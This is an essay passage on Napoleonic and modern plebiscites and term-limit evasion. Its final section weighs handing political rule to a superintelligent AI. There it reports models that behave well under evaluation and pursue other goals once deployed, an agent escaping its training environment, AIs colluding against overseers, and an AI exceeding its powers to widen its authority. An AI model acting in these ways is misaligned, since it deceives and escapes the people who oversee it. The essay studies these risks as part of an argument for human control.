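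Men who lose an ordinary election accept the result partly because they may win the next one, but the plebiscite of December 1851 took that prospect away from the men who voted no. It also cancelled a protection they had under the constitution, which required three quarters of the Assembly's votes for any revision so that a bare majority could not change the rules. Rousseau had pointed out that majority rule depends on an earlier agreement to accept it, and in 1851 that agreement included the three-quarters rule.

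"The people" was also a smaller group than the Bonapartists implied. France had nearly 36 million inhabitants in 1851, and about one in five voted yes. Women and Algeria's Muslims had to obey the result but could not vote. Many other governments of the period had the same fault, but it still weakens any claim that the whole nation approved.

*Ressusciter l'Empire* (2017) describes the theory that Napoleon III's supporters used to connect the two empires. They argued that voters had approved hereditary rule in 1804 and had never formally withdrawn their approval, so every king after 1815 was a usurper. Later generations had no say in the 1804 vote, and by December 1851 the youngest men who could have signed in 1804 were about 68. The 1793 declaration of rights had rejected the theory's premise that one generation can subject future generations to its laws.

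Louis-Napoleon had once seen the difficulty himself. In his *Rêveries politiques* ("Political Reveries", 1832), he proposed that the people should approve each new emperor when he came to the throne, and that the chambers should suggest someone else if the people refused. The Empire of 1852 had no such rule. When France voted again in May 1870, men under about 38 had been too young to take part in the 1852 vote that restored the Empire.

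### Six tests

Most of these arguments depend on a few practical conditions, which can serve as tests of whether a vote gave a ruler valid authority. Hugo required that voters be informed and free and that the count be accurate. Lieber required that voters have a real alternative. The law of agency suggests that authority should have a defined scope, and Rousseau, Mill and Popper give reasons for making it revocable.

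- **Information:** voters can learn what they are deciding and hear the case against it.
- **Freedom to refuse:** a man can vote no or stay at home without fear of punishment.
- **A real alternative:** voters know what will follow a no and can believe that it will happen.
- **An honest count:** the published result matches the votes.
- **Defined scope:** the ruler gains only the powers that the question or its text names.
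- **Revocability:** voters can take the power back by a lawful route that the ruler doesn't control.

| Test | 1800 | 1802 | 1851 | 1852 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Partly: published text, but a shrinking press | Partly: plain question, controlled press | No: opposition press silent | Partly: plain question, controlled press | Mostly: open campaign, confusing question |
| Freedom to refuse | No: open registers | No: open registers | No: martial law and arrests | No: mass deportations | Mostly: official pressure, but no terror |
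| Real alternative | Unclear: no plan for a no | Yes: he kept his ten-year term | Disputed: he promised a new Assembly | Yes, on the title: he stayed president | Partly: the older Empire, but no republic |
| Honest count | No: total doubled | Probably | Probably, at national level | Disputed | Mostly |
| Defined scope | Yes: complete text | No: 86 articles followed | No: five short promises | Mostly: title and succession | Yes: published reforms |
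| Revocability | Weak: ten-year term | No: for life | Weak: ten-year term | No: hereditary | No: only the emperor could ask |

"How many people really voted yes between 1800 and 1815?" covers the evidence on the registers and the count of 1800 and 1802. "Could people vote freely in 1851 and 1852?" covers the arrests, the press and the returns of those years. "Why did so many people vote yes?" covers the consequences of voting no, and "What powers did a yes vote hand over?" covers the powers. "Did the rulers keep their promises, and could voters remove them?" covers the vote of 1870.

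The most disputed question is whether the 1851 vote was free. George Sand may have been right that the people would have voted the same way without the terror. That would show that Louis-Napoleon was popular, but not that he had the people's consent, because people consent only if they are actually asked freely. Someone who cares mainly about what people wanted, as Weber did, will give the 1851 vote much more credit than Hugo could.

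The 1851 plebiscite offered a real alternative only to voters who trusted Louis-Napoleon to give up power if he lost, and most republicans surely did not. Even a large correction to the 1852 count would leave Napoleon III with a majority, so the dispute over that count is more about how much support he had than whether he won.

The 1870 vote does best on the six tests. *Revue politique et parlementaire* classes it as a plebiscite with the character of a referendum, halfway between the Bonapartes' other votes and later French practice. Its weakness is that voters had to give a single answer on both the reforms and the dynasty.

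Few elections anywhere would fully pass all six tests, so it is more sensible to treat most of them as matters of degree. Lieber doubted that a large country with a powerful bureaucracy could ever meet his conditions, and advised using such votes as rarely as possible. Revocability deserves the most weight, because only a later free vote can correct a result distorted by a bad count or by fear.

The appeal to the people did not let voters remove a ruler, because only he could call the vote. The ten-year terms of 1800 and 1851 were formal limits on his rule, but the first limit lasted only about two and a half years and the second only one year.

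The idea that voters could withdraw their approval was already present in the constitution of 1793. Article 115, which Lieber reprints, gave voters a way to start a revision. If a tenth of the primary assemblies in more than half of the departments demanded it, the legislature had to ask the whole country whether to call a new convention. Under Napoleon III, even discussing the constitution became illegal. *France nouvelle*, Prevost-Paradol's liberal critique of the Empire, quotes Troplong's July 1866 report to the Senate on a measure to forbid newspapers to discuss the constitution.

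## When have voters refused a ruler who asked for more power?

Voters have refused rulers mainly where opponents could campaign and people outside the government could check the count. It usually helped that a no vote would leave the country much as it was. The best-known refusals came in Uruguay in 1980, Chile in 1988, Zimbabwe in 2000, Venezuela in 2007 and Bolivia in 2016. Dictators almost never lose such votes, but they choose when to hold them, so their victories are weak evidence of what people want. Refusals have not always lasted. The presidents of Venezuela and Bolivia both gained the right to stand again within two years of losing.

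### How dictators use plebiscites

Adolf Hitler, like the Bonapartes, took new powers before asking voters to approve them. On 1 August 1934, the day before President Hindenburg died, Hitler's cabinet passed a law merging the presidency with his own office of chancellor. Germans voted on the change on 19 August, when he already held both offices, and about 90 per cent of valid votes were in favour. More than four million people voted no, although every party except his own was illegal.

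*The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* (Penadés and Velasco, 2023) covers authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008. More than 41 per cent of the regimes, and over 54 per cent of the countries, held at least one referendum. As under the two Napoleons, the executive normally picks the question and the date. Turnout is usually very high and the winning margin huge, and dictators "almost never lose".

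In earlier work the same two political scientists found that dictators tend to hold plebiscites early in a regime's life, and that such votes are more likely in homogeneous societies, under military rulers, and where the regime tolerates some competition. Matt Qvortrup and colleagues, whose 2020 study Penadés and Velasco summarise, looked only at votes with more than 99 per cent in favour, and linked them to ethnically divided countries and highly personal dictatorships. Both findings may be right, since a ruler who wants near-unanimity probably has a different aim from one who just wants to win.

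Penadés and Velasco-Monje (2024), in *Authoritarian personalism, institutional constraints, and plebiscitary rule*, found that dictators hold plebiscites often where one man dominates but a legislature or some other body can still obstruct him. Louis-Napoleon fits this pattern only in part. He held plebiscites in 1851, after the Assembly had blocked his second term, and in 1870, after the opposition had grown, but he also held one in November 1852, when his new chamber was obedient.

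Plebiscites may also help a regime survive. In Penadés and Velasco's main estimate, regimes that held at least one lasted over 46 per cent longer than those without one, after allowing for wealth, elections and type of regime. The risk of a coup fell in the first few years after a vote, stayed low for about ten more years and then returned to normal. Protest also fell for a few years, but the evidence is weaker because the effect is clear only in the model with the fewest observations.

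Their explanation is that a large yes vote, even one that nobody fully believes, stops opponents from finding out how many others agree with them. During Pinochet's "national consultation" of 1978 in Chile, clandestine leaflets told people not to say yes when they meant no. The same reasoning would apply to the French registers of 1802, where an opponent usually found the page for no votes blank.

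The 46 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of plebiscites on regime survival. A regime that falls in its second year has had little time to hold a plebiscite, so plebiscites are a result of long survival as well as a cause of it. Regimes tend to hold them early, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Strong rulers may also be more likely both to call a vote and to last.

A landslide in a plebiscite does not always keep the winner in power. In August 1953 the Iranian prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, asked voters to dissolve parliament. People cast yes and no votes in separate places, so everyone could see who was voting no. He won more than 99 per cent of the vote, but an American-backed coup removed him later that month.

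### Why the win rate says so little

A ruler's victories would be good evidence of his popularity if he did not choose when votes were held. Suppose he would win a free vote in three years out of ten and can tell which three. If he calls votes only in those years, he will win every one, even though most voters would refuse him in the other seven.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, give the best evidence that rulers choose in this way. They looked at 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's permitted time in office ran out, and found 60 attempts to get round the limit. Forty of these were attempts to amend the constitution, some put to a referendum and some only to parliament. All sixteen proposals to abolish the limit succeeded, but eleven of the fifteen proposals to add one term failed.

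If all presidents were equally strong, the agenda-setter model would predict the opposite, because voters should find a small increase in power easier to accept than a large one. Versteeg and colleagues think presidents who are sure of winning ask for everything, while those who are unsure ask for less and often lose anyway.

A president who doubts that he would win can also avoid the voters. Courts played some part in 30 per cent of the successful attempts, according to Versteeg and colleagues. In El Salvador, the Legislative Assembly abolished the limit on re-election in 2025 without a referendum. La Nación's *Bukele buscará un tercer mandato consecutivo en 2027 en El Salvador* (2026) reports that the president, Nayib Bukele, has since registered as a candidate for a third consecutive term. Nicaragua's rulers have also relied on a loyal legislature. The latest reform there lengthens terms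 to seven years and keeps opponents from standing, according to 14ymedio's *Nicaragua reforma su Constitución para blindar el poder de Ortega y Murillo* (2026).

Versteeg and colleagues point out that people who are afraid to criticise a ruler also mislead him, which helps explain why some rulers call votes and lose. Fifteen of the forty amendment attempts failed, twelve of them because of resistance the president had not expected. In Burkina Faso in 2014, President Blaise Compaoré seemed to have the votes in parliament for another term until protesters burned the building down, and he had to resign. A referendum is even riskier than a vote in parliament, because a divided opposition can unite around voting "no" on a set date.

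Qvortrup (2017), in *The Rise of Referendums*, disputes the idea that referendums are mainly a strongman's tool. He reports that the number of plebiscites in dictatorships has fallen, and that populist leaders who pushed for referendums have generally not got the result they wanted. The decline in plebiscites may partly reflect the smaller number of dictatorships since the Cold War, but his claim about populists fits Latin America fairly well.

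Welp and Whitehead's *Referendums about Presidential Mandates* lists every Latin American proposal between 1990 and 2022 for a popular vote affecting a president's time in office. Nine would have let presidents stand again, and six of those reached a vote. Voters approved three (Peru in 1993, Ecuador in 1994 and Venezuela in 2009) and rejected three (Panama in 1998, Venezuela in 2007 and Bolivia in 2016). The list leaves out the Bolivian constitution of January 2009, which also let the sitting president run again, according to Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins's *Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2011). If it is included, voters approved four of seven. The sample is small, but these presidents lost far more often than dictators have, even though they also chose when to hold the vote.

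### Five refusals

| Vote | What a yes would have done | Official no | What a no left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, November 1980 | Adopted a constitution giving the armed forces a permanent share in government | about 57% | Military rule, with no new constitution |
| Chile, October 1988 | Given General Augusto Pinochet eight more years as president | about 56% | A contested election the following year |
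| Zimbabwe, February 2000 | Adopted a constitution allowing President Robert Mugabe two more five-year terms | about 55% | The old constitution, with Mugabe still president |
| Venezuela, December 2007 | Changed 69 articles and ended the limit on President Hugo Chávez's re-election | about 51% | Chávez in office until early 2013 |
| Bolivia, February 2016 | Let President Evo Morales stand for another consecutive term | about 51% | Morales in office until January 2020 |

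Opponents could make their case in all five countries, though sometimes barely. Uruguay's generals controlled most of the press, but a few weeks before the vote they allowed a televised debate between two opposition politicians and two defenders of the text. In Chile each side had fifteen minutes of free television time a night for almost four weeks. Zimbabwe's no campaign brought together trade unions, churches, civic groups and a new opposition party. In Venezuela students led the marches against the reform, which Chávez's former defence minister, Raúl Baduel, compared to a coup.

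Chile is the clearest test of how much the voting rules mattered, because Pinochet had won two earlier plebiscites. By the official figures, he won about three quarters of the vote in 1978 and two thirds in 1980, with no electoral register and with his opponents largely silenced. In 1988 there was a register, opposition parties were legal, and he lost. The severe recession of the early 1980s had also cost him support, so the rules do not explain the whole change. He probably overrated his popularity because he had never faced a fair vote. Penadés and Velasco report that he turned down several chances to avoid the 1988 plebiscite, and quote Orlando Sáenz as saying that Pinochet "lived in a world of make-believe".

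The count was hardest to falsify in Chile. The opposition placed its own people at polling stations across the country and added up the results itself. The government was slow to publish its figures that night, and before Pinochet admitted defeat, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the no had won. In Venezuela, opposition witnesses could compare the machines' totals with paper slips. Bolivia had foreign observers, and pollsters' quick counts showed a narrow no on the evening of the vote. In Zimbabwe, officials who answered to the government ran the count. Mugabe seems to have lost partly because he did not expect a contest, and only about a quarter of voters turned out.

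Voters in Zimbabwe, Venezuela and Bolivia risked little by voting no, because the president would stay in office and the existing constitution would still apply. In Chile, Pinochet's campaign warned that a no vote would bring back the chaos of the early 1970s. His opponents answered with cheerful advertisements, and his own constitution helped them because it set out what would happen after a no vote.

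Uruguay does not fit this explanation. Voters there could expect only more of the same military government if they voted no. They most likely refused because the generals had presented their rule as temporary and the proposed constitution would have made part of it permanent. An easy alternative is also not enough to make voters refuse. In France, a no vote in 1802 or 1852 would have kept the existing government, but hardly anyone voted no.

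### What happened after the no

Uruguay's generals accepted the result, opened talks with the political parties and left office in 1985. Chile held its election in December 1989, and the opposition candidate, Patricio Aylwin, became president the following March. According to Matthei, Pinochet asked the other members of the junta for emergency powers on the night of the plebiscite and they refused. Voters could hardly have enforced the result alone, so the other commanders' unwillingness to overturn it mattered a great deal.

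Mugabe went on television to accept the defeat of his proposed constitution. Within weeks, veterans of the independence war were occupying white-owned farms with his government's support, and the opposition faced violence in the parliamentary election that June. The no vote blocked the constitution but did not weaken his hold on power, and he ruled until a coup in 2017.

Chávez conceded too, but said he had failed only "for now". Venezuela's constitution barred him from submitting the same reform again during his term, so he used a different procedure, an amendment, and asked voters only whether to lift the limits on re-election for all elected officials. Governors and mayors who had gained nothing from the first proposal now had a reason to campaign. On 15 February 2009 he won with about 55 per cent of the vote.

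Between the two referendums, the no vote grew from about 4.5 million to 5.2 million, while the yes vote grew from 4.4 million to 6.3 million, so Chávez won mainly by bringing out supporters who had stayed at home in 2007. Venezuelans therefore changed the result by voting, which is a fair defence of asking them twice. But a president who can keep asking until he wins, and does not have to ask again afterwards, has a large advantage. Altman, in *Voting until you get the result you want*, treats the heavy use of referendums in Latin America as a sign of weak institutions.

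Morales did not ask the voters again. In November 2017 Bolivia's constitutional tribunal, which Welp and Whitehead describe as co-opted, ruled that all elected officials could stand indefinitely, despite the constitution and the previous year's vote. It argued that term limits violated a candidate's political rights under the American Convention on Human Rights. Morales ran in October 2019 and claimed victory. Observers from the Organization of American States reported serious irregularities, though some researchers later disputed their findings on statistical grounds. After weeks of protest the head of the army suggested that Morales resign, and he did. Welp and Whitehead think that overriding the referendum may have helped cause the protests. In December 2023 the tribunal reversed its position on indefinite re-election.

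In April 1969 Charles de Gaulle asked French voters to approve a reform of the Senate and the regions, and said he would resign if they refused. The reform would not have lengthened his term, but he had made the vote a judgement on himself. About 52 per cent voted no, and he left office the next day. Napoleon III's constitution had not required a ruler to resign after losing a plebiscite.

### Recent approvals

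In 2020 Russia held a vote that closely resembled the plebiscites of the first Napoleon. In March, President Vladimir Putin signed a package of some 200 constitutional amendments that parliament had passed. Under one of them, his previous terms no longer counted, so he could stay in office until 2036. Others protected pensions and defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman, and voters had to accept or reject the whole package. Bookshops were selling the amended constitution before voting ended.

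In Russia's 2020 vote on constitutional changes, 78 per cent officially voted yes on a turnout of 68 per cent. The statistician Sergei Shpilkin compared polling stations and found that the yes vote rose suspiciously where reported turnout was unusually high. He estimated that about 22 million of the 58 million yes votes were anomalous. If he is right, the yes side would still have led by more than two to one without them. As in 1800, officials seem to have inflated a vote that the ruler was already winning. But Putin's opponents could not campaign freely, and nobody knows how many people they would have persuaded.

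Turkey's vote of April 2017 was much closer. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan asked for an executive presidency nine months into a state of emergency, which followed a failed coup and brought mass arrests. He won by 51.4 per cent to 48.6, a margin of about 1.4 million votes. During the count, the electoral board decided to accept ballots without the official stamp, and a Council of Europe observer said this could have affected up to 2.5 million votes. That does not show that Erdoğan lost, but it leaves the result in doubt, whereas no adjustment to the Russian figures casts doubt on the outcome there.

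Some approvals reflect both a ruler's control and his popularity. In Rwanda in 2015, about 3.6 million people signed petitions to let President Paul Kagame stand again, and Versteeg and colleagues put the yes vote at 98.9 per cent for an amendment that could keep him in power until 2034. They note that his approval ratings are high and that the country has recovered under him, but also that his party has a representative watching every ten households. It would be hard to tell how many Rwandans voted yes out of gratitude and how many out of caution, as it is with French voters in the returns of 1802.

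Guinea has approved two constitutions in five years, each for a different ruler. In March 2020, according to the official results, about nine in ten voters backed a text that President Alpha Condé then used to seek a third term. Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew him eighteen months later and promised not to stand for office. In September 2025 Doumbouya put forward his own constitution, which dropped the ban on junta members standing and lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven. The official result was 89 per cent yes on a turnout of 86 per cent. The main opposition parties rejected the figures. They had called for a boycott, which is hard to reconcile with such a high turnout. Doumbouya won the presidential election that December.

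Voters in Guinea-Bissau approved wider presidential powers ahead of an election due in December 2026, with 70 per cent in favour on provisional results (Ncube, 2026, *Guinea-Bissau Votes 70% for a Presidency With Far More Power*).

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, describes referendums on abolishing presidential term limits as "particularly dangerous" in its *Report on Term-Limits Part I*, because the sitting president usually calls them, directly or indirectly, and so can use the office's power to try to remove a limit on that power.

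### Letting voters ask the question

Napoleon III decided when voters could judge him, but some Latin American countries have tried to give voters that power through recall referendums. Citizens can collect signatures to force a vote on removing an official before his term ends. Welp and Whitehead list six attempts to recall a president, of which only two reached a vote. Electoral authorities blocked two in Ecuador and two in Venezuela, where President Nicolás Maduro controlled the electoral council. Chávez faced a recall vote in 2004 and survived with 59 per cent.

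The other recall vote, held in Mexico in April 2022, was promoted by President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's own party, which tried to word the question as whether he should continue in office. His critics mostly stayed away because they preferred him to finish his single term and leave. Turnout was under 18 per cent, far below the 40 per cent needed for a binding result, and over 93 per cent of those who voted wanted him to stay. About three million people had signed the petition for the recall, but little more than one million voted to remove him.

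## What does the French case say about authorizing an AI to rule?

The French plebiscites are a warning against using a single yes vote to authorize an AI to rule. French voters had no lawful way to take power back from either Napoleon, and both emperors fell only after losing a war. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, might never lose a war. The French case is much less useful for judging whether an AI would govern well, because an AI could build up a long record before anyone voted on it, and might turn out to be wiser and kinder than either emperor.

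The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes AIs that only answer questions, AIs that carry out one command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns," which have an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad, long-range goals. An AI could be a sovereign in this sense without holding an office or winning a vote. But if a government asked people to approve one, they would face much the same kind of question as French voters did. The closest French equivalent to such a mandate is the 1802 article that let the Senate settle whatever the constitution had left open, and voters had no say on that article.

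### The argument of November 2026

Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios on 25 November that a view common inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep it. The sources were describing their colleagues' opinions, not company policy. A spokesperson told her that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often publicly argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

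Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February 2026 Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

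Amodei answered the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that it was absurd to suggest he did. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a central authority might decide more efficiently but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him calling the first "a terrible idea" and his view of the second "mixed".

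The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Most of those remarks fit his distinction, since making a car safer does not involve governing anyone. The 2024 idea fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

Axios presented two rival executives as pushing back against Anthropic's view, but both had spoken before its report appeared, and neither named the company. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said earlier that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a New York Times conference, he too called a gradual handover "a terrible idea". None of the three men defends rule by AI in public,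 so they disagree mainly over whether handing over more and more tasks ends in handing over government.

### The best case for a handover

People who favour handing rule to an AI often start from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that these cars crash less than human drivers do, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They then imagine an AI that could demonstrably stop epidemics and prevent wars better than any human government. If the AI would stop an epidemic that would kill a million people under human officials, a citizen who insists on the officials is accepting a million deaths to keep people in charge. On this argument, refusing the AI would be irrational and perhaps wrong.

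This is a better argument than the one Louis-Napoleon's supporters had in 1851. They asked voters to weigh a promise against a fear, while a defender of AI rule might one day cite measured results. Hobbes, who based obedience on protection, could easily have accepted it.

The car example works because everyone agrees on what a good journey is, and anyone can count crashes. People disagree about whether pensions matter more than schools, and counting outcomes won't settle it. A passenger also chooses the destination and can sell the car. So the argument strongly supports giving an AI tasks where people share a goal and can stop using the AI, but it gives much less support to letting the AI choose the goals. Disaster prevention falls between the two, because nearly everybody wants fewer epidemics, but how much surveillance or quarantine to accept is a political decision.

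### Why being good at it may not be enough

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests the idea on a modest version of an AI ruler. The AI has a limited field, such as checking that states keep to a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role and must renew its authority at intervals. Rost assumes that the AI honestly tries to do its job, but still finds structural failures on four of his six criteria: legitimacy, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience if something goes wrong.

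Rost's argument about legitimacy starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power needs a justification that citizens can follow. Some AI reasoning is hidden only because researchers lack the tools to read it. But some might be beyond human minds even with full access, unlike a 200-page court judgment, which is difficult but which a diligent reader can get through. If an AI used only reasoning that people could follow, Rost argues, it would lose the advantage that made it worth having.

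That may be too pessimistic. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, people can follow proofs they could never have invented. An AI might discover policies that no human would have thought of and still defend them in terms that people can test. Political arguments are rarely as easy to check as proofs, though, so this probably reduces the problem without removing it.

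Another possible answer is to judge the AI by its record, as patients judge a doctor whose science they do not understand. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But they must be able to judge the results for themselves. Rost objects that a far more capable AI would change the world so much that people could not tell what would have happened without it, and that it could also shape the measures they judged it by. Historians have a milder version of this problem with Napoleon III, since they cannot say exactly how much of France's growth he caused, even though they can compare France with neighbours he did not govern.

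Existing institutions get by with imperfect oversight because their checks can fail separately. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint another one. All these checks depend on overseers who can judge the bank's work. Rost argues that if an AI is far more capable than its overseers, the checks fail together. The checks on the first Napoleon also failed together, but that was because he appointed most of the men who were supposed to restrain him. With a superintelligence, the checks could fail together even if every overseer were honest and independent.

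People can withdraw a ruler's authority only if the ruler accepts correction. A superintelligence could probably overcome such limits, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that it would accept them. Rost allows that an AI might come to endorse them through its own reasoning. His historical comparison is the Roman dictator, who received full powers in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. The arrangement worked while other Romans could punish a man who stayed on, and it ended with Julius Caesar, who became dictator for life.

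Rost takes his criteria from democratic theory, so one could object that an AI was bound to fail them. He replies that not every institution fails them, since central banks largely satisfy the one on accountability. This shows that the criteria distinguish among human institutions, but it won't persuade someone who thinks only results matter. That person's disagreement with Rost is the old one about Mill's good despot.

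*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" as Weber did, to mean what people believe about their rulers. Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. Social media platforms let far more people speak in public, yet many users asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri wants bodies that the public already recognises to make the rules for AI, explain them in familiar language, and give people a real chance to challenge decisions. The chance to challenge matters most, because a regime can manufacture belief, and many people believed in Napoleon III.

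Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law, which would unsettle theories that trace the law's authority to its human origins. A government might use a plebiscite to supply a human origin for such law. The vote of December 1851 similarly gave popular backing to a constitution that Louis-Napoleon had not yet written.

### What would be familiar from France

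**A promise of competence when institutions look exhausted.** *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compares Congress to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree who takes a day to say hello. It argues that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress takes to act. Amodei is calling for better policy, not for AI to replace Congress, but somebody else could easily use the same complaint to argue for AI rule, much as Bonaparte used the failings of the Directory. A crisis would help them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard that he expects much of the governance of AI to take shape "in a state of crisis" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

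Whoever sets the question limits what the public can decide. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, complains that AI companies ask the public how to adjust the technology and never whether to build it. Anthropic and a nonprofit group once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. In 1804 the French could likewise vote on who would inherit the Empire but not on whether to have one. Lovely is sure that no public would vote to build a machine that replaces its labour. He offers no poll, and the French results suggest that the answer would depend heavily on the wording and the alternative offered.

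Survey evidence on AI in government is thin. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people whether they would support cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an AI. About 51 per cent of Europeans said yes, while 69 per cent of people in Britain were opposed. The survey predates ChatGPT, and its question combined two proposals, so some people may have said yes only because they wanted fewer politicians.

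AI could also take over the job of asking people what they want. Researchers have used language models to predict how people would rate policy statements and to summarize what a group wants. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that the popular will does not exist independently of the procedure used to elicit it, so every such tool includes choices about what counts as representative. The paper recommends using these tools to aid discussion, and warns against using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions after the fact. It cites Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one citizen and then decides who will run the country. An AI ruler that also measured its own approval would have more control over the result than Lucien Bonaparte had in 1800.

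The take-it-or-leave-it model from the French case also applies to a vote on AI rule. Suppose 10 on its scale means that an AI makes every public decision, and the median voter again prefers 4. If AI already runs the power grid and the hospitals before the vote, a no vote means switching it off, with a result near 0. The median voter will then accept anything up to about 8, which is as far from 4 as 0 is.

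A belief that AI rule is inevitable has a similar effect. If our voter expects a no to end in 10 anyway, that outcome is six points from what he wants. An offer of 9 is only five points away, so he takes it and may even feel relieved. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture and giving only his own views, Ball calls this belief the "silent consensus" of his industry and asks how people might keep control instead. He thinks the belief is mistaken, partly because AI has put far fewer people out of work than people who hold it would have predicted, but he admits that he could be wrong.

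Rost describes three ways in which an AI with limited authority could gain broad authority. Legislatures might see it do well in one field and lawfully give it another, until they had little left to decide. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers and win approval afterwards because it had succeeded. And since public problems overlap, it could always find a reason to extend its work into the next field. Napoleon's Senate used versions of all three. The first is the hardest to object to, because a democratic majority approves each step.

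### Where the comparison breaks down

Fear of what would follow Napoleon's death did more than any other argument to turn him from a ten-year consul into a hereditary emperor. An AI has no natural lifespan, so that argument would not apply to it. But death also limits a ruler's term, and an AI would lack that limit, so on balance the warning gets stronger. Succession would still be a question, because developers regularly replace AI models with new versions. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has told investors that each Claude model speeds up work on the next. Amodei says he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models fully autonomously. An AI ruler that designed its replacement would have more say over the succession than Napoleon gained in 1802, when he could only propose names.

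People could test an AI before giving it power, which weakens the French warning more than any other difference. Voters in 1800 had to judge a young general on his battles, whereas an AI could run in simulations or govern one narrow field for years. However, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, whose work Rost cites, identified conditions under which a model could behave well during evaluation and pursue other goals once in use. Testing powerful models can also be dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its training environment.

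The warning from the French case is considerably stronger for an AI, which might also be far more persuasive than any Bonaparte. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people online. When it had basic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive in about 64 per cent of the debates that did not end in a tie. Today's models are much more capable. Louis-Napoleon had to silence newspapers and arrest organisers, and historians can point to the arrests. A sufficiently persuasive AI could leave the press free and the ballot secret, and still persuade nearly everyone. The vote might then pass most of the six tests of valid authority while being poor evidence of what people would have concluded for themselves.

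Critics of rule by experts often argue that no group of people has ever had the knowledge or virtue it would need. That argument could fail against a superintelligence, which might be both competent and benevolent, but the objection about control would remain. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, that even a perfectly aligned AI far beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control". In France, Napoleon III seems to have been sincere about several of his causes, but voters still couldn't stop his wars.

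The gravest difference between the French case and rule by an AI is that nobody might be able to remove the AI. French voters could not end the Second Empire, but Prussia and its allies did. Human rulers also depend on people who can refuse them, such as the Chilean commanders who would not help Pinochet overturn his defeat in the 1988 plebiscite. An AI that directly ran the police, the army's machines and the tax office would need very few people to cooperate. If rival states had their own superintelligences, an outside defeat would still be possible, but a war between them could be worse than the rule it ended.

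### What conditions would help?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Rost puts the number of signatories at more than 133,000.

The statement does not define buy-in. A large majority cannot be enough, since by the official count 99.9 per cent of those who voted in 1804 said yes. The statement's best feature is that it would require approval before anyone builds a superintelligence, when people could still vote no and keep the world they know. But an early vote may not be a careful one, as the French votes of 1802 and 1852 suggest. The statement also leaves unclear whose approval would count. A superintelligence built in one country could affect everybody,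 so most of the people it governed might have had no vote, like the Muslims of Algeria under Napoleon III.

Fixed terms did little in France, where both ten-year terms gave way to longer rule before they expired. An AI's authority would at least need to lapse unless people renewed it, and nobody could be allowed to ask for an extension early. Someone must also be able to take over. If no one remembers how to run the hospitals without the AI, the voter's choice is back near 0 on the scale above. A term limit would mean very little without trained people and working institutions in reserve, though keeping them would be expensive and would give up some of the efficiency that made the AI attractive.

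Someone would have to decide whether an AI had exceeded the limits on its powers. Rost suggests restricting an AI to fields where people can judge the results, with independent reviewers to determine where its powers end and rules for emergencies written in advance. He also suggests that several AIs with different aims might check one another, though they might instead learn to cooperate against their overseers. A ruler can also take control of the body that reviews its powers, as Napoleon did with the Senate. Amodei has suggested joint oversight by a group of elected governments, which he said would take years. Lovely replies that Amodei also thinks enormously powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year.

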